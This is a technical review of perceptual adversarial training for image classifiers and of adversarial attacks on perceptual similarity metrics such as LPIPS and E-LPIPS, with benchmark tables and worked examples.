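Raising the bound from 0.4 to 0.5 more than quadruples union accuracy, almost entirely because accuracy under the spatial attack rises, while accuracy under L2 falls slightly. Comparisons between PAT and other methods therefore depend heavily on how well each method's bound was chosen. The difference between the two PAT rows on CIFAR-10 also comes largely from their bounds. The test attacks had an average distance of 1.13 when measured with AlexNet, only 13% above the training bound of 1.0. Their average was 0.88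 when measured with a PAT-trained ResNet-50, which is 76% above the self-bounded network's training bound of 0.5.

Attacking every training image instead of only the correctly classified ones raised self-bounded PAT's union accuracy from 21.9% to 26.8% but lowered its clean accuracy from 82.4% to 74.5%.

The size of the training bound also helps explain an odd result in the first table, where PAT resists StAdv and recolouring attacks better than networks trained specifically against them. Under StAdv, a network trained on StAdv images had 53.9% accuracy, while AlexNet-bounded PAT had 64.5%. Laidlaw and colleagues guessed that a wider range of training images helps even against a single kind of attack, so they retrained the specialist networks at double the usual bound. The StAdv specialist's accuracy then rose to 76.1%, and the recolouring specialist's rose from 65.0% to 81.2%, above PAT's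 71.0%. Both specialists still had almost no resistance to L2 attacks.

### Why PAT might generalize

Laidlaw and colleagues base their explanation on their finding that LPIPS, unlike pixel norms, gives similar distances to different kinds of attack that are about equally visible. A slight spatial distortion can have a large L2 distance because it changes many pixels near edges. An L2 ball large enough to include it would also include noise strong enough to spoil the picture, and a network can't train well on such noise. Under LPIPS, the distortion would be about as far from the original image as much fainter noise, so one moderate bound could cover both.

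The results partly fit this explanation. The largest gains over L2 training are against spatial attacks, which pixel norms measure badly, and spatial robustness rises sharply as the radius of the training ball approaches the distance of the test attacks. However, LPIPS is only moderately better than L2 as a measure of visibility. In slides by Laidlaw and colleagues, L2 has a correlation of 0.88 with visibility in the crowd study, compared with 0.94 for LPIPS.

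In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) argue that adversarially trained networks may resist only the patterns of perturbation they saw in training, particularly their sparsity, meaning how few pixels they changed. They found that PAT's perturbations resemble those of L2 attacks, and that an L1 attack, which can make large changes to a few pixels, reduced the accuracy of both PAT and L2-trained networks to 0% on ImageNet-100. This is good evidence that PAT's protection has gaps. But the explanation can't be complete, because PAT was more than twice as accurate as the L2-trained network under the spatial attack, which should not happen if it had learned only L2-like patterns.

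### Failure inside the LPIPS ball

The argument for PAT is that training makes the network robust throughout the LPIPS ball, and that the ball contains the other attacks. The first claim fails at the bound that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. Under LPA with an AlexNet distance of 0.5, no PAT network in the two main tables kept more than 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or 2.4% on ImageNet-100. If the union included LPA, union accuracy could be no higher than these figures.

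One possible explanation for the low accuracy under LPA is that the test bound was larger than the training bound. This probably explains the result for AlexNet-bounded PAT on ImageNet-100, since the training command in *perceptual-advex*, the code that Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi released with the paper, sets a bound of 0.25. But on CIFAR-10 the AlexNet-bounded network was trained with a bound of 1.0, twice the test bound, and LPA still reduced its accuracy to 9.8%.

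The weak training attack is a more likely cause. Fast-LPA took ten steps in training, while LPA took up to 200 in the tests. The first Wasserstein defence had the same problem. Liang and colleagues also note that when the inner search stops far from the worst case, the weight update can point in a misleading direction. But nobody has shown that a stronger training attack would fix PAT. The ball may be too large for a ResNet-50 to stay accurate throughout it.

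The self-bounded results are better. A PAT-trained ImageNet-100 network, apparently the self-bounded one, kept 39.6% accuracy under the stronger version of self-bounded LPA at 0.25, its training bound. So PAT seems to have given that network some resistance to perturbations within the ball defined by its own activations, but little to those within the roughly comparable ball defined by AlexNet's. Both ImageNet-100 PAT networks had about 30% accuracy under PPGD, the weaker perceptual attack.

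In the crowd study, LPA's perturbations at this bound were more visible than those of most other attacks. The recolouring attack's perturbations were even more visible, but self-bounded PAT kept 45.1% accuracy against them, so visibility alone doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy under LPA.

PAT's robustness to unseen attacks was observed for the attacks in these tables and does not follow from robustness to every perturbation within an LPIPS distance of 0.5. An attacker who knows about LPIPS can search within that distance directly for weak points, and a new kind of attack might happen to find the same ones.

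## Later tests of whether perceptual training generalizes, from 2021

Later work tested whether a better version of PAT could stay accurate inside the LPIPS ball, where LPA had defeated the original, and whether PAT's resistance would extend to attacks not used in the first tests. It also gave pixel-norm training a fairer chance to match PAT.

### A stronger solver inside the LPIPS ball

LPA and PPGD enforce the LPIPS limit only approximately, so a PAT network may stay accurate under them just because they search poorly. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with PyGRANSO, a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. PyGRANSO requires only the gradients of the loss and of the LPIPS distance, and it sets step sizes automatically.

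Such a solver tries to raise the loss and satisfy the distance limit at the same time. Without a cap on the loss, it can keep raising the loss of an image that already fools the classifier but is still beyond the limit. Liang and colleagues therefore capped the margin loss at 0.01, just above 0, where the classifier becomes wrong. Once an image reaches the cap, the solver can improve only its distance.

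An L-infinity bound sets a separate limit on every pixel value. PWCF (PyGRANSO with constraint folding) folds these limits into one by taking the L2 length of the violations. For example, violations of 0, 0.03 and 0.04 become a single violation of 0.05. The combined violation is zero only when every limit holds.

They attacked an ImageNet-100 network that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained with AlexNet-bounded PAT. An attack counted as a success only if the final image was within an AlexNet distance of 0.5 of the original.

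| Attack | Final images outside the bound | Success |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 0% | 38.5% |
| Fast-LPA | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| LPA | 0% | 97.0% |
| PWCF | 0% | 100% |

LPA had already succeeded almost every time, so the new solver's three-point gain matters mainly because it brings the network's robust accuracy at this bound down to zero on the tested images.

Fast-LPA, PAT's training attack, left 41.6% of its images outside the bound, which supports the earlier inference that PAT trains on a larger ball than the stated one. Of the 58.4% that ended inside, almost all fooled the network. Even the training attack therefore defeats the finished network at this bound, so a weak training attack is a less convincing explanation for PAT's failure. The ball may be too large for the network to learn, or the training bound may have been below 0.5. (The network's file name contains the figure 0.5, but the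 released training command sets 0.25.)

PAT did much better when the same solver searched pixel-norm balls. Liang and colleagues combined PWCF with APGD, a version of PGD from AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. The network kept 40.9% accuracy at an L2 bound of 4.7 and 45.2% at an L-infinity bound of about 4/255. Laidlaw and colleagues had measured 41.0% and 46.8%, so PAT's resistance to these attacks is probably not a product of weak testing.

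### A bound on the harm from an unforeseen attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when training against one threat model should help against a larger one. They call the training threat model the source, $S$, and the attacker's threat model the target, $T$. An attack is unforeseen if $T$ contains everything in $S$ and more. By this definition, LPA at an AlexNet distance of 0.5 is not unforeseen for a PAT network trained at 1.0, because the test ball lies inside the training ball.

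Write $L_S$ and $L_T$ for a network's average worst-case loss under each threat model. Split the network into a feature extractor $h$ and a final classifier $g$. The variation of $h$ over the target is the largest difference between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x_1,x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\right]$$

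Suppose that the output of $g$ changes by at most $\sigma$ per unit of change in the features, and the loss by at most $\rho$ per unit of change in that output. Then

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The original image belongs to $S(x)$, so the worst loss over $S$ is at least the loss on the original. The gap for one image is therefore no larger than the difference in loss between the worst image in $T$ and the original. Both images are in $T(x)$, so their features differ by no more than the maximum in the definition, and their losses differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times that maximum. With $\rho = \sigma = 1$ and a variation of 0.4, an unforeseen attack can raise the average loss by at most 0.4.

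A defender who doesn't know $T$ can't compute $V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an expansion function $s$ bounds the target variation in terms of the source variation, $V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$. The function must be increasing and approach zero as the source variation does. For a single pixel with feature $h(x) = wx$, a source radius of 1 and a target radius of 2, the variations are $2|w|$ and $4|w|$, so $s(v) = 2v$ works. If the source contains only the original image, the source variation is always zero, so no such function exists in general.

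Dai and colleagues prove that a linear $s$ exists for Lp balls and a class of linear feature extractors, but they have no proof for deep networks. For those, they measured 315 saved versions of a CIFAR-10 network for each source and found the smallest multiplier that covered all of them. The multiplier was 1.72 when the L-infinity bound increased from 8/255 to 16/255, and 16.12 when the source was an L2 bound of 0.5 and the target also included L-infinity changes of 8/255. A small source variation guarantees little when the multiplier is as large as 16.12, and they acknowledge that their bounds can be loose.

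### Variation regularization

The theory suggests penalizing variation over the source during training. Variation regularization (VR) adds a second search to the adversarial training objective:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'),y) + \lambda \max_{x',x'' \in S(x)} \lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2$$

The first term uses the usual attack. For the second term, PGD adjusts two images at once to push their features as far apart as possible, and training then pulls them back together. In the main experiments, the features are the network's raw class scores. A network can satisfy the first term by keeping the correct class barely ahead, but the second also requires its scores to stay nearly constant.

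VR also helps when training uses no perceptual distance. Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against an L2 attack with a bound of 0.5, then tested it on the union of that attack, larger L2 and L-infinity attacks, StAdv, and ReColorAdv. Union accuracy rose steadily with the VR strength $\lambda$, from 0.3% without VR to 11.8% at $\lambda = 1$, while clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. An appendix to *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* gives union accuracies of 6.1% at $\lambda = 0.25$ and 9.3% at $\lambda = 0.5$.

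The next table shows how adding VR to AlexNet-bounded PAT affects percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each column is one network, with its training bound and VR strength. Union accuracy covers the same four attacks as in the original CIFAR-10 tests, and LPA has a bound of 0.5.

| Test | 0.5, no VR | 0.5, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.5, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.0, no VR | 1.0, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
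| Clean | 86.6 | 86.9 | 85.1 | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| L-infinity | 38.8 | 34.9 | 31.4 | 28.7 | 29.4 |
| L2 | 44.3 | 40.6 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 35.1 |
| Spatial | 5.8 | 9.4 | 44.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 |
| Recolouring | 60.8 | 64.6 | 80.5 | 67.5 | 70.7 |
| Union | 2.1 | 3.7 | 24.9 | 27.8 | 28.8 |
| LPA | 2.2 | 2.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 30.8 |

At a bound of 0.5 without VR, PAT performs much like the L2 training that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, which had 7.8% accuracy under the spatial attack and a union accuracy of 4.0%. Measuring distance with LPIPS was therefore not enough to protect against spatial attacks. PAT also needed either a large bound, which lowered clean accuracy by 15 points, or VR, which lowered it by 1.5. The network with a bound of 0.5 and $\lambda = 0.1$ seems the most useful of the five, since its union accuracy is within four points of the best and its clean accuracy is much higher than at a bound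 of 1.0.

VR also produced the first substantial accuracy under LPA, about 30% at both bounds. The true robust accuracy may be much lower, since LPA typically needed far larger distances than the attack of Rony and colleagues to fool a CIFAR-10 network. PWCF succeeded completely, but against a network trained without VR, so its success does not show how VR would fare. The sudden rise from 2.2% to 29.7% when $\lambda$ doubled is another reason to test VR with a stronger solver.

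### Training on perturbed activations

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, looked for a cheaper form of perceptual training. Suppose that LPIPS used only one layer of the classifier. Let $\phi$ be the part of the network up to that layer and $h$ the rest. An LPIPS attack looks for a pixel change $\delta$ that maximizes the loss of $h(\phi(x+\delta))$ while the activations move by at most $\varepsilon$. Write $u$ for that movement. Relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) searches for $u$ directly:

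$$\max_u\; L(h(\phi(x)+u),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert u\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

This drops the requirement that some real image produce the new activations. The hard projection is no longer needed, because returning $u$ to the ball only requires shortening it.

Suppose a one-pixel image has activations $(x, 2x)$, the later layers output the first activation minus the second, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Changing the pixel by $t$ moves the activations by $(t, 2t)$, a distance of $2.24t$, so a real attack can change both the pixel and the output by at most 0.045. The relaxed attack can move the activations by $(0.071, -0.071)$, which changes the output by 0.141, although no pixel value produces the resulting activations. An exact solution to the relaxed problem is therefore at least as strong as any real attack, but training against it uses some of the network's capacity on activations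 that no image can produce.

The full method perturbs several layers, each with its own bound, and takes a single gradient step. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 for PAT and 1.3 for pixel-norm training. Under LPA, the RLAT network was more accurate than networks trained with PAT or an L2 bound. But Kireev and colleagues had chosen all three training bounds to suit ordinary image damage, so this comparison does not include PAT at the large bounds where its union accuracy was best.

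### Common corruptions

Noise, blur, bad weather and compression alter many images without any attacker. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are standard test sets with 15 such corruptions at five levels of severity. The corruptions are not optimized to fool the model, so these test sets measure average performance on unfamiliar images rather than worst-case robustness.

Accuracy on corrupted images depends heavily on the size of the training bound. With L-infinity training at 1/255, Kireev and colleagues measured 82.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. At the usual 8/255, accuracy was 73.8%, slightly below an ordinary network's, because the larger bound also reduced accuracy on clean images. The table compares methods, with results in percent. ImageNet-100-C contains the same 100 classes as ImageNet-100.

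| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| PAT | 93.4 | 80.6 | 71.5 | 45.2 |
| L2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |
| AugMix with consistency term | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |
| The same with RLAT | 94.8 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 61.1 |

For PAT on ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues used the published networks, whose bounds suit adversarial attacks, so that result is not a fair measure of the method. On CIFAR-10 they tuned PAT's bound, and L2 training still beat PAT by almost three points. RLAT beat L2 training by less than one point on each dataset.

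AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered images, helps far more than any adversarial method alone. Adding RLAT to AugMix gains another one to two points, so their benefits seem partly different.

### The ImageNet-UA attacks

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) created ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that defenders must not use in training. It first had six attacks, including adversarial fog and snow. Because the attacks differ in strength, Kang and colleagues divided a network's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy they could get from training on that attack. On ImageNet-100, the best average score was 50.7 out of 100 for L2 training and 42.3 for L-infinity training. The best L2 network was trained at a bound of 9.4, twice the 4.7 in Laidlaw and colleagues' main tests, so L2 training at a large bound is the stronger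 baseline for PAT to beat.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rewrote the paper, a version of which also appeared as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023), and enlarged the benchmark. The new benchmark averages accuracy over eight main attacks, including wood-like rings, randomly coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope"), shifted colour bands, snowflakes and elastic warping. Each attack uses PGD to search for the most harmful settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake.

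On 100 ImageNet classes, PAT averaged 26.2% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for the best pixel-norm training, and adding VR raised PAT's average to 29.5%. This is good evidence that PAT's advantage is not limited to the attacks Laidlaw and colleagues chose. But its 3.6-point lead is less than half its average lead over L2 training in their own ImageNet-100 tests.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested large and pretrained networks on all 1,000 classes, which is a harder task, so PAT's 26.2% can't be ranked among these results (in percent):

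| Network | Average | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, L2 bound of 5 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 0.3 | 15.4 |
| ViT-base, L-infinity bound of 4/255 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 8.1 | 27.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 27.7 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 14.2 |

DINOv2, a large vision transformer pretrained on images without labels, had no adversarial training, but its average accuracy is twice that of the L2-trained ResNet-50. The choice of network also matters, since a ViT with L-infinity training did almost as well as DINOv2. The two models have nearly opposite strengths, as adversarial training helps most against fine changes such as the JPEG attack, and pretraining helps most against large shapes and warping. These results suggest that comparing PAT with pixel-norm training on a ResNet-50 leaves out pretraining and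 network choice, two of the largest influences on unseen-attack accuracy.

Extra data can have a similar effect. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, L2 training reached 45.8%, L-infinity training with 50 million generated images reached 51.5%, and training on a learned mixture of L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations reached 51.1%. The paper describes the 51.1% as a gain from a pixel-norm baseline of 21.4%, which is inconsistent with the 45.8% for L2 training in its table.

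### Average and worst-case results in MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 published CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. It too scores each network relative to a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on the same attack. If the specialist has 60% accuracy and a network has 30%, the network scores 50. The benchmark reports the average score over all attacks and the lowest single score.

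A network trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks with extra data had the highest average, 67.8. A network trained on L2 attacks with a million synthetic images scored 65.4 and had 91.8% clean accuracy. PAT, PAT with VR and one other network were in fourth to sixth place, and PAT's clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

Some of this gap comes from training data rather than the choice of distance. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues added a million synthetic images when training a ResNet-18 with PAT, and its average rose to 69.1. They used weaker pixel-norm attacks there, so the result does not prove that PAT would lead the ranking, but it does show that PAT can match the best pixel-norm training on average if both have extra data.

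PAT with VR had the best worst-case score, 3.3 out of 100, followed by plain PAT at 3.0. A network that had never trained on adversarial examples came third at 2.5. A half-point lead has little practical value when scores are this low, and all 16 networks did worse than random guessing against at least one attack.

More training with PAT raised the average score but lowered the worst one, and elastic attacks caused the decline. Adding synthetic images left the worst score about the same. The smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, generally scored higher than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, perhaps because large networks fit the training attack too closely.

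### Results for each type of perturbation

PAT is not the most accurate method against small pixel changes. Its accuracy is close to that of L2 training on ImageNet-100 and clearly below that of networks trained on the norm being tested on CIFAR-10. Adding VR at a bound of 0.5 widens the gap.

PAT has its clearest lead against StAdv, a spatial attack, where its relative score of 50.4 was the highest of the 16 networks in *MultiRobustBench*. This lead does not extend to elastic attacks, which move pixels in smoother patterns. The best score against those was 38.5, from a network trained on L-infinity attacks with synthetic images.

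PAT with VR reached 80.5% accuracy under the colour-changing attack ReColorAdv, the best result in its table. However, this attack may be fairly easy to withstand at the bound its designers chose. In Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal's experiments, adding it to an L2 attack lowered an L2-trained network's accuracy only from 66.7% to 66.5%.

Models trained with PAT are slightly more robust on average than models trained with pixel-norm bounds against the eight ImageNet-UA attacks, several of which cover parts of the image with overlays or simulated weather. Pretraining without any adversarial examples also gives large gains against the attack that draws polygons over the image, so a perceptual bound is only one way to improve robustness.

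Against common corruptions, L2 training with a small bound matches or beats PAT, and data augmentation beats both by a wide margin. Perceptual training is most useful here when added to augmentation as RLAT, which takes little extra compute.

**Changes within an LPIPS bound.** PAT without VR fails completely against PWCF on ImageNet-100 at an AlexNet distance of 0.5. Adding VR raises accuracy under LPA to about 30% on CIFAR-10, but LPA is a weaker attack than PWCF.

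## Attacks on the similarity metrics themselves, 2019 to 2023

LPIPS compares the activations of a neural network, so an attacker can fool it in much the same way as they would fool a classifier. LPIPS is differentiable with respect to every pixel, and PGD can use the gradient to raise or lower the LPIPS distance between two images. This matters for PAT because PAT uses LPIPS to define which images its training attack may use.

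### Distances that are too small or too large

A metric may give a small distance to a change that people can easily see. An LPIPS bound then admits visibly altered images. PAT's training attack can return images that people would label differently, and training on them teaches the network to ignore changes that affect the correct label. Even if the labels stay correct, the network may lose accuracy on clean images by learning to resist visible changes. In testing, the same error makes a classifier seem less robust to invisible changes than it is. For example, LPA at an AlexNet distance of 0.5 left the ImageNet-100 PAT networks with at most 2.4% accuracy, but some of those failures may be on images that differ visibly from the originals.

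A metric may also give a large distance to a change that people can't see, so the bound omits an attack it should cover. PAT never trains on the omitted images, and a test with the same bound leaves them out, so measured accuracy can be high even when an invisible change fools the classifier. This error is more dangerous for a defender because it makes the defence look stronger than it is. A certificate for an LPIPS ball wouldn't cover these images either.

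No bound can exclude a visible change and allow an invisible one if the metric assigns the visible change a smaller distance. For example, if the visible change has a distance of 0.3 and the invisible one has a distance of 0.9, any bound that allows the invisible change also allows the visible one.

### Attacks on LPIPS in both directions

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen produced both errors deliberately in *E-LPIPS*, with the two searches mentioned earlier. To find a visible change with a small distance, they pulled a photograph $a$ towards a different photograph $b$:

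$$\min_x \lVert x-b\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(a,x) \le \varepsilon$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to the LPIPS distance between $a$ and a slightly noisy copy of it. Under a good metric, $x$ should stay about as close to $a$ as the noisy copy does. Across 30 photographs, when LPIPS used SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier than VGG, $x$ was about 15 times as far from $a$ in L2 distance as the noisy copy was. This is almost as bad as the result with VGG.

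To find an invisible change with a large distance, they exchanged the roles of the two distances:

$$\max_x\; d(a,x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert a-x\rVert_2^2 \le \varepsilon$$

With SqueezeNet, the LPIPS distance rose to 1.74 times the average distance between different photographs, compared with 3.12 times for VGG.

*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar search against LPIPS with AlexNet. For nearly every ImageNet-100 validation image, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 raised the LPIPS distance above 0.5, the main bound that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe such changes as nearly imperceptible. This seems optimistic, because 0.05 is about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and people in the crowd study noticed many L-infinity changes of 8/255. Newer metrics have a similar weakness. In *LipSim* (2023), an attack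 with an L2 bound of 1.0 raised the mean distance under DreamSim, another learned metric, from 0 to 0.6.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also tested PAT against attacks that used a different metric. They replaced LPIPS in the two perceptual attacks, LPA and PPGD, with R-LPIPS, their own version with weights fitted to resist attack, and kept the bound at 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of AlexNet-bounded PAT fell from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA and from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD.

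R-LPIPS gave much smaller distances than LPIPS to the same altered images, so a bound of 0.5 probably allows larger changes under R-LPIPS, which alone could explain the drop. Another possible explanation is that the new attacks use invisible changes that LPIPS wrongly excludes.

### Over-sensitive and blind directions

The same network can make both errors because its sensitivity depends on the direction of a change. For a small change $v$ to an image $x$, the original, squared form of LPIPS is approximately

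$$d(x,\,x+v) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^\top H v$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. There is no first-order term because the distance has its minimum, zero, at $v=0$. If $v$ has L2 length $r$ and points along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the distance is $\lambda r^2/2$. LPIPS is over-sensitive to changes along eigenvectors with very large eigenvalues and almost blind to those with eigenvalues near zero.

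Kettunen and colleagues estimated these eigenvalues for ten images. The largest was on average 4,540 times the mean. At 64 by 64 pixels, the largest was about 112 million times the smallest. Since LPIPS distance grows with the square of the change's length $r$, a change in the least sensitive direction has to be about 10,600 times as long as one in the most sensitive direction to produce the same distance.

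People are also more sensitive to some patterns than to others. In Sen and colleagues' study, they noticed a uniform shift in the macaw photograph at about four times the L2 distance at which they noticed a PGD pattern. Human sensitivity varies more than that across all patterns, but a factor of 10,600 still seems far too large.

### Averaging over random transformations

E-LPIPS, the metric that Kettunen and colleagues propose, makes four changes to LPIPS with VGG:

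1. It applies the same random transformation $T$ to both images and averages the distance over many such transformations. $T$ can shift the images by up to seven pixels, mirror them, swap their axes, reorder or dim their colour channels, and shrink them by a factor of up to eight.
2. It compares activations from every convolutional layer, as well as the pixel values themselves.
3. It switches off a random 1% of the activations in each evaluation, a technique called dropout.
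4. It replaces max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small block, with average pooling.

The new distance is $\mathbb{E}_T[d(T(x),T(y))]$, where $d$ is LPIPS with the last three changes.

Max pooling can hide changes from later layers because it keeps only the largest activation in each block. If a block has activations 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, raising the 0.2 to 0.8 leaves the maximum at 0.9, so the change does not reach later layers. Average pooling would pass the change on, because the average rises from 0.375 to 0.525.

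A two-pixel image shows why averaging over transformations can help. Suppose $H$ has eigenvalues of 100 for the first pixel and 0.01 for the second, so the metric barely responds to changes in the second pixel. Mirroring the image swaps the two values. Averaging over both versions gives each pixel an eigenvalue of 50.005, so the metric responds equally to both. Averaging doesn't even out the sensitivity of real metrics this completely, but an attack then has to work on many versions of an image instead of one.

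Kettunen and colleagues added the changes one group at a time, repeating the search each time for visible differences between images that gave a small distance. Lower numbers in the table mean the image stayed closer to the original.

| Metric | L2 distance reached, relative to the noisy copy |
|---|---|
| LPIPS with VGG | 16.3 |
| With all layers and average pooling | 14.5 |
| With shifts, rotations and swaps | 10.8 |
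| With colour changes | 6.3 |
| With shrinking | 4.6 |
| With dropout (full E-LPIPS) | 3.0 |

In the other direction, the search raised the E-LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly altered copy to 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs. This is a large improvement on LPIPS with VGG, whose figure was about five times as high, but it is still high for a slight change. The eigenvalues are also more even. In a simplified version without dropout, the largest was 25,600 times the smallest, so the required lengths of change differ by a factor of 160 instead of 10,600.

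The extra robustness of E-LPIPS did not reduce its agreement with human judgments on BAPPS. It scored 69.2%, between LPIPS with VGG (68.7%) and LPIPS with SqueezeNet (70.1%). Precise distances are slow to compute because Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations, each about 10% slower than an LPIPS evaluation.

Random transformations had already failed as a defence for classifiers, because an attacker can average gradients over the transformations. Ghazanfari and colleagues therefore doubt E-LPIPS, but they argue by analogy and did not attack the metric itself. Kettunen and colleagues had used gradient averaging in all their tests of E-LPIPS. They suggest that a metric is harder to fool than a classifier because the attacker has to control activations throughout the network, not just change the final output. They do not claim a theoretical guarantee, and a stronger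 search might find more effective attacks.

### Reversing a metric's ranking

Ghildyal and Liu tested a much wider range of metrics. They used the 12,227 BAPPS triplets on which all five judges had chosen the same distorted version as closer to the reference. For each metric, they separated the triplets on which its choice matched the judges' from the rest. They then perturbed the version that the metric had rated closer, to try to make the metric rate the other one closer.

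Suppose the two versions are at distances of 0.3 and 0.5 from the reference. The attack succeeds if a small change to the first version raises its distance above 0.5, which reverses their ranking. Counting these reversals makes metrics with different scales comparable, since a 10% increase in LPIPS may not mean the same as a 10% increase in SSIM.

They used three attacks. FGSM could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 and PGD by up to 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 6/255 and 4/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The third attack changed a single pixel and needed only the metric's scores, not its gradients.

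The table gives results in percent. The attack columns show the share of the metric's initially correct rankings that each attack reversed. The last column is the share of all 12,227 triplets that the metric ranked correctly both before and after PGD, which is comparable to a classifier's robust accuracy. WaDIQaM-FR is a learned measure of image quality.

| Metric | Correct before attack | Reversed by FGSM | By PGD | By one pixel | Correct after PGD |
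|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7 | 39 | 24 | 43 | 60.5 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 70 | 54 | 18 | 37.5 |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3 | 87 | 99.9 | 31 | 0.1 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4 | 64 | 78 | 82 | 20.4 |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8 | 77 | 88 | 66 | 10.5 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 27 | 21 | 67 | 72.4 |

LPIPS with AlexNet agrees with people most often before the attack, but after PGD it agrees far less often than L2, the distance it was meant to improve on. DISTS is almost as accurate as LPIPS before the attack and is the most robust to PGD, though changing a single pixel reverses its judgment on two-thirds of triplets. A stronger version of PGD, with steps almost four times as large and the same limit, reversed 88% of triplets for AlexNet and 94% for VGG.

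A small error in distance can cause a reversal if the metric already rated the two versions almost equal. The triplets on which LPIPS disagreed with people were usually closer to a tie, and PGD reversed 99% of them for AlexNet.

Ghildyal and Liu's results on other images also suggest that near-ties matter. They selected 256-pixel triplets with clear human preferences from the PieAPP dataset. PGD reversed the rankings given by L2 on 6% of correctly ranked triplets, by DISTS on 4% and by LPIPS with AlexNet on 73%. On images of the same size from CLIC, an image-compression challenge, the figures were 99.5%, 87% and 100%. The robustness of L2 and DISTS therefore depends heavily on the choice of triplets, while LPIPS did badly on both sets.

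Ghildyal and Liu did not have new participants judge the perturbed images, relying instead on the size of the changes and their own inspection. This seems adequate for PGD, since a faint pattern is unlikely to reverse a unanimous choice between two plainly different distortions. The one-pixel results are weaker evidence about invisible changes, because a bright dot could be noticeable in a 64-by-64-pixel patch.

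These attacks all increase a distance, so they concern changes that a bound might wrongly exclude. Ghildyal and Liu also ran PGD in the opposite direction, perturbing the more distant of the two distorted images in each triplet to bring it closer to the reference. This reversed the ranking by LPIPS with AlexNet on 59.9% of the triplets it had ranked correctly. A nearly invisible perturbation can therefore lower the LPIPS distance of a visibly distorted image, which could place the image within a bound that should exclude it.

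### Transfer between metrics

An attacker may not know which metric a system uses, so Ghildyal and Liu attacked the AlexNet version of LPIPS and tested the resulting images on other metrics. The spatial attack StAdv reversed LPIPS's ranking in 4,658 image triplets. They discarded the triplets with larger or possibly visible changes, which left 2,726. They also attacked these with PGD, both alone and on top of the StAdv changes.

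The table shows the percentage of correctly ranked triplets whose ranking each attack reversed using 20 PGD steps. The shift-tolerant LPIPS is their own 2022 version of the AlexNet metric.

| Metric tested | StAdv | PGD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| SSIM | 4 | 21 | 26 |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| LPIPS, VGG | 6 | 35 | 43 |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS, AlexNet | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| E-LPIPS | 21 | 26 | 33 |
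| DISTS | 6 | 24 | 33 |
| PIM | 31 | 33 | 39 |

The attacks transferred to every metric, but much less often than they succeeded against their original target. On average, traditional metrics were harder to reverse than learned ones.

A metric that resists transferred attacks can still be vulnerable to direct ones. WaDIQaM-FR has the lowest transfer rate when both attacks are combined, yet a direct PGD attack reversed its ranking almost every time. Using a second metric to check LPIPS would catch many attacks designed only for LPIPS, but an attacker who knew about both could optimize against both.

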